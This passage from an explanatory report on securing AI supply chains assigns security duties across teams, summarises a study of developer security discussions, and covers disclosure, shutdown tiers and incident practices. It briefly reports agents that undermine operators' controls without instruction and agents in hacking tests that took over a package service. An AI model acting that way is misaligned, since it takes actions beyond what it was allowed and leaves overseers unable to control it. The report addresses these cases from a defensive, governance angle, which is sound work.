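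CoSAI sets no penalty for a party that neglects its share. It tells organisations to put consequences and remedies in their contracts.

### Who does what inside the organisation

CoSAI suggests a governance committee with an executive sponsor and a lead for each layer. The leads come from compliance, security, application development, platform engineering and vendor management. CoSAI allows 30 days to list the company's AI systems and suppliers, then 90 days to set up the committee, revise contracts and rehearse incidents. Oracle thinks some companies may prefer to build reviews into their normal engineering work so that they don't slow it down. CoSAI's committee suits a company that buys its models, since vendor management represents the model layer. A company that trains its own models needs a researcher to represent that layer, and one that owns its data centre also needs somebody from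 facilities.

**Machine-learning researchers** choose many of the models, datasets and packages that enter the system. Their choices can be hard to reverse. AWS points out that the only fully effective way to remove data from a model is to delete it from the training set and train a new version. Researchers need platform engineers to give them a separate place to run untrusted code, one convenient enough that they don't use the main cluster instead.

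**Data engineers** keep track of where data came from, where the copies are and when to delete them. A model can't apply access rights to information it has learned or received in a prompt, so AWS tells customers to limit the data that reaches the model to what the user is allowed to see. To do this, data engineers need application developers to pass on the user's identity and managers to decide how sensitive each dataset is. Oracle warns that companies often clean their training data but neglect the personal data that passes through a retrieval system during use.

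**Platform engineers** run the clusters and inference servers, manage credentials and install updates. They need researchers to tell them when a job can safely stop, and managers to accept the lost computing time.

**Security staff** look for likely attacks, test defences and lead the response to incidents. AI widens incident response because a model can cause harm even when nobody has broken in. Security staff will need researchers to help them recognise abnormal behaviour by a model. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main incident guide to cover attacks involving AI, and may add a second part on misuse and malfunction. Participants in the workshop behind the plan also wanted clear responsibilities across suppliers and access to useful evidence. Platform engineers have to set up logging before an incident so that investigators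 have records to examine.

**Procurement staff** collect evidence from suppliers and negotiate the contract. CoSAI recommends that they ask a cloud provider for at least a summary of penetration tests, deadlines for handling incidents, and a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor assesses how well a company's controls worked over a period. It suggests asking a model provider for test results, documentation of the training data and a software bill of materials. Procurement staff need security engineers to read these documents, because a clean audit may not cover the product the company is buying. They also need other departments to tell them about AI services that employees have signed up for on their own.

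**Facilities staff** control doors, power and cooling, and often let outside contractors into the building. They need to know which racks hold sensitive models, which visitors to expect and which employees have left.

**Executives** provide the money and decide which risks to accept. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft published in October, explains how technical risks should reach them. Teams keep registers of the risks they know about, which feed into a risk profile for the whole enterprise. Suppose a platform team can't patch a server without interrupting a month-long training run. If the team records the problem in its register, an executive can pay for the interruption or accept the risk, ideally under their own name.

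All these teams can use NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, by Megas and colleagues, as a common reference. Its three focus areas are securing the parts of AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST closed comments on 30 January 2026, so the details may still change.

### What developers of AI projects report

In *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Nguyen, Le and Babar, who also traced flagged Hugging Face models into GitHub projects, studied which security problems developers discuss and how they fix them. They started with 687,653 Hugging Face models that had at least one download and one "like", followed links from the models' pages to GitHub, and collected about 2.2 million discussions from the two sites.

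Searching for words such as "vulnerability" found only about 1% of the discussions, so the researchers trained a small language model to recognise security discussions. This raised the share to 14%, or 312,868 discussions. They then read a sample of 753 and sorted the contents into 32 kinds of issue and 24 kinds of solution. While drawing the sample, they discarded 116 discussions, about 13%, that were not about security. If the same error rate holds throughout, roughly 40,000 of the 312,868 are not about security either.

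The table shows how often issues and solutions appeared in the sample. One discussion could contain several.

| Area | Issues | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The project's own software and systems | 945 | 369 |
| Outside packages, tools and services | 339 | 289 |
| Models | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

The most common type of fix, in 24% of the sampled discussions, involved dependencies, such as upgrading or replacing a package with a known flaw. Safer coding was next at 16%, and included checking inputs and loading models from safetensors instead of pickle. Unsafe file loading came up 85 times.

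The largest group of issues, in 35% of discussions, was incompatible software that crashed or became unstable. Nguyen and colleagues count these failures as security issues because they affect availability, but many security teams would treat most of the crashes as ordinary bugs. Even without this group, software and systems account for far more issues than models and data combined.

Only 320 of the 312,868 discussions, about one in a thousand, linked to a CVE number. This exaggerates how much the CVE list misses, because most compatibility problems would never qualify for a CVE number and several people may discuss the same flaw. Even so, a company that watches only for new CVEs will miss warnings that developers have already posted.

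A problem in one team's area often needs another team's fix. In one discussion of "image-scaling attacks", in which an attacker manipulates an input image to deceive a model, the proposed solution was to check inputs more strictly in the surrounding software. That is a job for engineers rather than the people who trained the model. Only 28% of the solutions involving dependencies addressed a dependency problem, and 25% addressed incompatible software.

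The study covers open-source projects, so it may not reflect work on closed models. It also doesn't show which employees at a company do the repairs. Few people discussed solutions for models and data, though some solutions may exist elsewhere, since Nguyen and colleagues point to defences in the research literature that have not become practical tools. For now, a platform engineer can often look up a fix that another project has used, while researchers and data engineers have far fewer fixes to consult.

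### Reporting a flaw and warning those affected

Someone who finds a flaw in another organisation's software should normally report it privately first. In coordinated disclosure, the finder gives the maintainer reasonable time to prepare a fix and publishes the details once users can protect themselves. The maintainer is responsible for answering reports, fixing the flaw and saying which versions it affects. Some projects in the study had adopted written policies for reporting vulnerabilities.

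Secrecy is less useful once an attack has begun. When attackers put a cryptocurrency miner in Ultralytics, a computer-vision package, developers compared their findings on a public GitHub page, which collected more than 150 interactions. If they had waited for an official record, other users would have been exposed for longer. Nguyen and colleagues cite research that found delays of up to 392 days before vulnerabilities appeared in formal databases.

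LiteLLM's October breach began with an unfinished repair. An employee who finds a flaw should report it to someone who can fix it and make sure the repair has an owner and a deadline.

Engineers should rarely contact customers alone, because they may know only part of the story. They should tell whoever writes the warnings what they have found, and say so if a public statement turns out to be wrong. The company has to authorise someone to send a short warning before the investigation is complete, which might have helped Fireworks' customers.

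### Refusing a launch and stopping a system

Refusing to launch a system is harder than reporting a flaw in it, since a launch has a date, a budget and people waiting for it. If one engineer objects, a manager may just ask a different engineer. A company can help by agreeing in advance which tests a system must pass. For agents that act mostly without supervision, CoSAI wants the shutdown mechanism tested every month or after each deployment. If the company requires a system to pass this test before launch, an engineer who refuses to approve one that failed is only applying the rule.

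Staff also need to know who may stop a system that is already running. CoSAI gives an example with five levels of intervention:

| Level | What happens | Response time | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Automatic guidance after a minor breach | No immediate deadline | Software |
| T2 | Redirection when the agent approaches a limit | 5 minutes | Operations staff |
| T3 | Pause and review after a breach of policy | 1 minute | Senior operations staff |
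| T4 | Halt after a safety violation | 10 seconds | Incident commander |
| T5 | Emergency shutdown | Immediate | Security chief or another executive |

More senior people make the more urgent decisions. This should be the other way round at night, when executives are the hardest people to reach. Nobody can read an alert, understand it and call an incident commander within ten seconds, so software or the person on duty has to be able to stop the system without asking for approval. Senior staff can decide afterwards whether to restart it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule after the Hugging Face attack is more practical because the people who receive the alert pause the activity themselves. Half an hour may still be too long when an agent acts every few seconds.

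In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA released ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices cover agents that undermine an operator's controls without being instructed to. They advise developers to watch for unexpected activity, stop unwanted behaviour, confirm that it is contained before agents resume work, and notify the government. The advice on containment applies to OpenAI, which resumed its hacking tests in July two days after finding that agents had taken over a package service.

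### Does duty follow the power to fix a fault?

One argument is that whoever has the power to fix a fault has the duty to fix it. Giving the duty to someone who can't act prevents no harm, and whoever has the power can sometimes protect thousands of others at once, as Anyscale could by changing Ray's default settings. Under Microsoft's rule, however, the duty in that case would fall on Ray's operators, because they install and configure it.

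Practitioners can object that this puts the blame on whoever works closest to the machine. A platform engineer may know how to install a patch but be unable to because a manager won't interrupt a training run or has cut the team that would do the work. After a breach, the records show which engineer looked after the server but may not show who turned down the request for more staff.

The objection is right about who should take the blame, but it doesn't defeat the argument. The power to fix something includes the time, money and permission to do it, so an executive who withholds these takes on the duty that comes with them. CoSAI similarly distinguishes the party responsible for doing a piece of work from the party accountable for the result. The engineer still has a smaller duty to explain the problem clearly, preferably in writing, and to say what the repair would require. A risk register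 is useful because it records both the warning and the decision.

A company might also try to avoid security duties by using only finished products, because it then can't patch the inference server or inspect the weights. It would still be responsible for which suppliers it chooses, what data it gives them and whether it withdraws their access.

Volunteer maintainers are the hardest case, because sometimes only they can release a fix but they lack the means to do it quickly. It seems fair to expect them to say openly when they can't keep up, and to expect companies that profit from their packages to write fixes or pay someone else to write them.
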